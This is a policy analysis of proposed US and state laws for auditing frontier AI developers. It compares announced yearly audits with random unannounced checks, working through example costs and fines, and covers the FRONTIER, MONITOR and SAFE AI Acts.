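Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump on September 29, 2026. In December, the six companies that had signed added dates to their commitments. According to Stan, each company has promised, besides an external auditor, to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. Each has also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

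A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the first findings two years later and still have kept its promise. None of the dated commitments requires it to publish those findings or act on them. The minimum standards aren't due until a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so an auditor that starts promptly will have no agreed standard to apply. The commitments may still be useful, because they give auditors and companies a chance to work out access and security before any law requires an audit.

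The US government has been approving some releases informally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI limited a launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Because there is no published rule for these approvals, developers can't know in advance what evidence will be enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats all developers alike.

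### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with support from both parties. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. OpenAI endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

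The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework, as in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so vague promises would no longer help a developer pass. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid.

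The bill would also require the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This resembles the vigilant incentives that Bova and colleagues propose, and it has the same weakness, since the regulator can't punish a verifier for missing a fault that never comes to light. The bill partly makes up for this by letting the regulator order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier finding. But verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent to carelessness. Developers would also still choose their own verifiers.

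Another weakness is the bill's definition of a frontier model, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the audits would not cover those models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalizing the administration's current practice. A developer would gain a lot if a model that should have failed passed by luck, so the false-acceptance rate would have to be very low.

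Approval also takes staff. Discussing a similar proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that an approval requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the responsible agency can keep up with every release. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

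### Auditors inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The regulator could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, which would give the evaluators another claim to check. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three bills but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is long enough for about five major releases.

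California's Assure Act would use outside auditors instead. State lawmakers introduced it in early December 2026, and it isn't law. It would place auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that it would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development.

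Resident auditors remove the problem of predictable dates, but they would still need rotation and outside checks on their own work.

### A known audit or a secret lottery

To see how a yearly audit differs from a random one, suppose the developer in the running example makes 12 releases a year. As before, skimping on a release gains it $20 million, the fine is $100 million, and an audit costs $2 million and exposes skimping 80% of the time.

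If the overseer announces that it will audit the September release, the developer complies for that release, because it would otherwise expect to pay $80 million, and skimps on the other 11 releases. If the overseer instead holds a secret lottery for each release, with a 26% chance of an audit, the expected penalty for skimping on any release is $20.8 million. This is slightly more than the developer would gain by skimping, so it complies every time.

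| Plan | Average cost per year | Releases protected | What the developer expects to make by skimping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, of a release the developer knows in advance | $2 million | 1 of 12 | $220 million |
| Secret lottery with a 1-in-12 chance for each release | $2 million | None | $160 million |
| Secret lottery with a 26% chance for each release | $6.2 million | All 12 | Nothing |

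The extra $4.2 million a year protects 11 more releases. If each violation does $50 million of harm to the public, as in the running example, the extra spending prevents $550 million of harm. The middle row shows that secrecy isn't enough on its own. An overseer with only $2 million would do better to announce its one audit than to keep it secret, because a 1-in-12 chance of an audit doesn't deter anyone.

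The 26% lottery would make the overseer's costs uneven. In about one year in 15, the overseer would have to pay at least $12 million for six or more audits of this developer.

Neither plan works if the developer gains far more from skimping. For example, skimping on any release might be worth $300 million because it helps the developer win a race. Even a guaranteed audit carries an expected penalty of only $80 million, so the developer would skimp on all 12 releases under every plan in the table.

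If the overseer can also block a release before launch, a guaranteed audit is enough to deter skimping, but a 26% chance of an audit is not. For a release that could decide a race, guaranteeing the audit is therefore more important than keeping it secret.

Most developers probably won't gain equally from every release. If only one of the 12 releases is worth $300 million and the overseer can tell which, it can announce an audit of that release, with the power to block it, and use the 26% lottery for the other 11. This protects all 12 for about $7.7 million a year.

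The comparison slightly understates how well the laws work, because a real yearly audit covers the whole year rather than one release. If every release is certain to be audited, a 20% chance of exposing skimping on each is enough to deter it. A $2 million audit spread over 12 releases might achieve that against a careless developer, and would then protect all 12 for a third of the cost of the lottery. It would probably fail against a developer that forges its records carefully or commits violations that leave no record.

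### What the fines can deter

The $100 million fine in the running example is much higher than the maximum fine in Illinois or California. This table shows the largest gain each fine could deter if an audit were certain to happen and had an 80% chance of exposing the violation.

| Fine | Maximum | Largest gain it could deter |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.8 million |
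| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $2.4 million |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | $72 million |
| EU, company with a turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion |

In Illinois, a $1 million fine could not outweigh a $20 million gain from skimping on a release, no matter how much auditing was done. If a court counted skimping on 12 releases as 12 violations, the fines would total at most $34 million, compared with a gain of $240 million.

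Publishing the audit report might deter developers more than the fine does. For a first violation, complying saves the developer money only if exposure would cost it at least $24 million in lost business. A company that sells to banks or governments could lose that much, but the developer chooses what to redact from the published report and has a reason to redact its violations.

The FRONTIER Act's daily fine works well for violations that continue. At $1 million a day, a violation worth $20 million stops being profitable after 25 days if an audit is certain. The fine works badly for a violation that is over in a day, such as skipping the final test before a launch. The July text also fines the largest developers for refusing access, missing reports or misleading the regulator, but not for failing to fix inadequate safeguards that a verifier finds. The government could still suspend the model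 if the danger were imminent, or fine a developer that had broken its own framework.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough that the Commission could deter a violation worth $20 million to a developer by evaluating one release in 50. To deter a violation worth $300 million, it would have to evaluate one in four. These figures assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If a developer expects a tenth of that, the Commission would have to evaluate one release in five to deter the smaller violation, and even evaluating every release would not deter the larger one.

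### The case for a known date

Auditors can compare developers fairly if they visit all of them in the same months and ask the same questions. If one developer's audit covers March and another's covers the week before a big launch in October, a difference between them may reflect the timing. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. With a shared yearly audit, one report could serve several states.

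Audits on a known date also cost less, because the few firms that can audit a frontier model can plan their staff's time, and developers can arrange access and interviews once a year.

Due process is another argument for announcing audits in advance. A developer that knows the standard and the date can gather its evidence and prepare its answers, and the FRONTIER Act gives it 14 days after a report to say how it will fix any faults. A surprise audit ordered by an official can look like punishment, especially if the developer has just criticised the government. Even a fair lottery can spread the burden unevenly. If two developers each make 12 releases a year and each release has a 26% chance of being audited, there is a 5% chance that in a given year one developer gets five or more audits while the other gets at most one.

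Finally, an overseer can't quietly skip an audit whose date everyone knows.

### What unannounced checks would add

None of these arguments applies to a violation that a developer can fix before the auditors arrive, so the two kinds of audit can be combined. The yearly audit, with a published date and the same questions for every developer, would cover governance, the framework and the records of past tests. Random checks would cover whatever the developer can change quickly. Adding the full 26% lottery to a yearly audit would cost about $8.2 million a year for each developer in the example, or $49 million for six. The checks could be cheaper than full audits if they only had to establish whether a few safeguards were working that day.

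Random selection can also answer the complaint about due process. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant for a surprise inspection if the employer refuses to let them in, but that they can get one by showing they chose the business under a general, neutral plan. A lottery with a published rate and a draw that anyone can check is clearly neutral. The developer would keep its right to answer any finding before the overseer imposes a penalty.

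Illinois can't easily add surprise checks to its current system, because a developer that hires the auditor can find out when the auditor will come. The state would have to choose the dates itself or require contracts that let the auditor choose them. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to allowing surprise checks, since the regulator could order an extra assessment of the largest developers at any time. But under the July text, the regulator must need the assessment for a purpose such as reproducing a finding or following up an incident, and the developer may learn of the order before any auditor arrives. Congress could add random selection to the list of purposes and require the developer to preserve its logs and settings once it receives the order.
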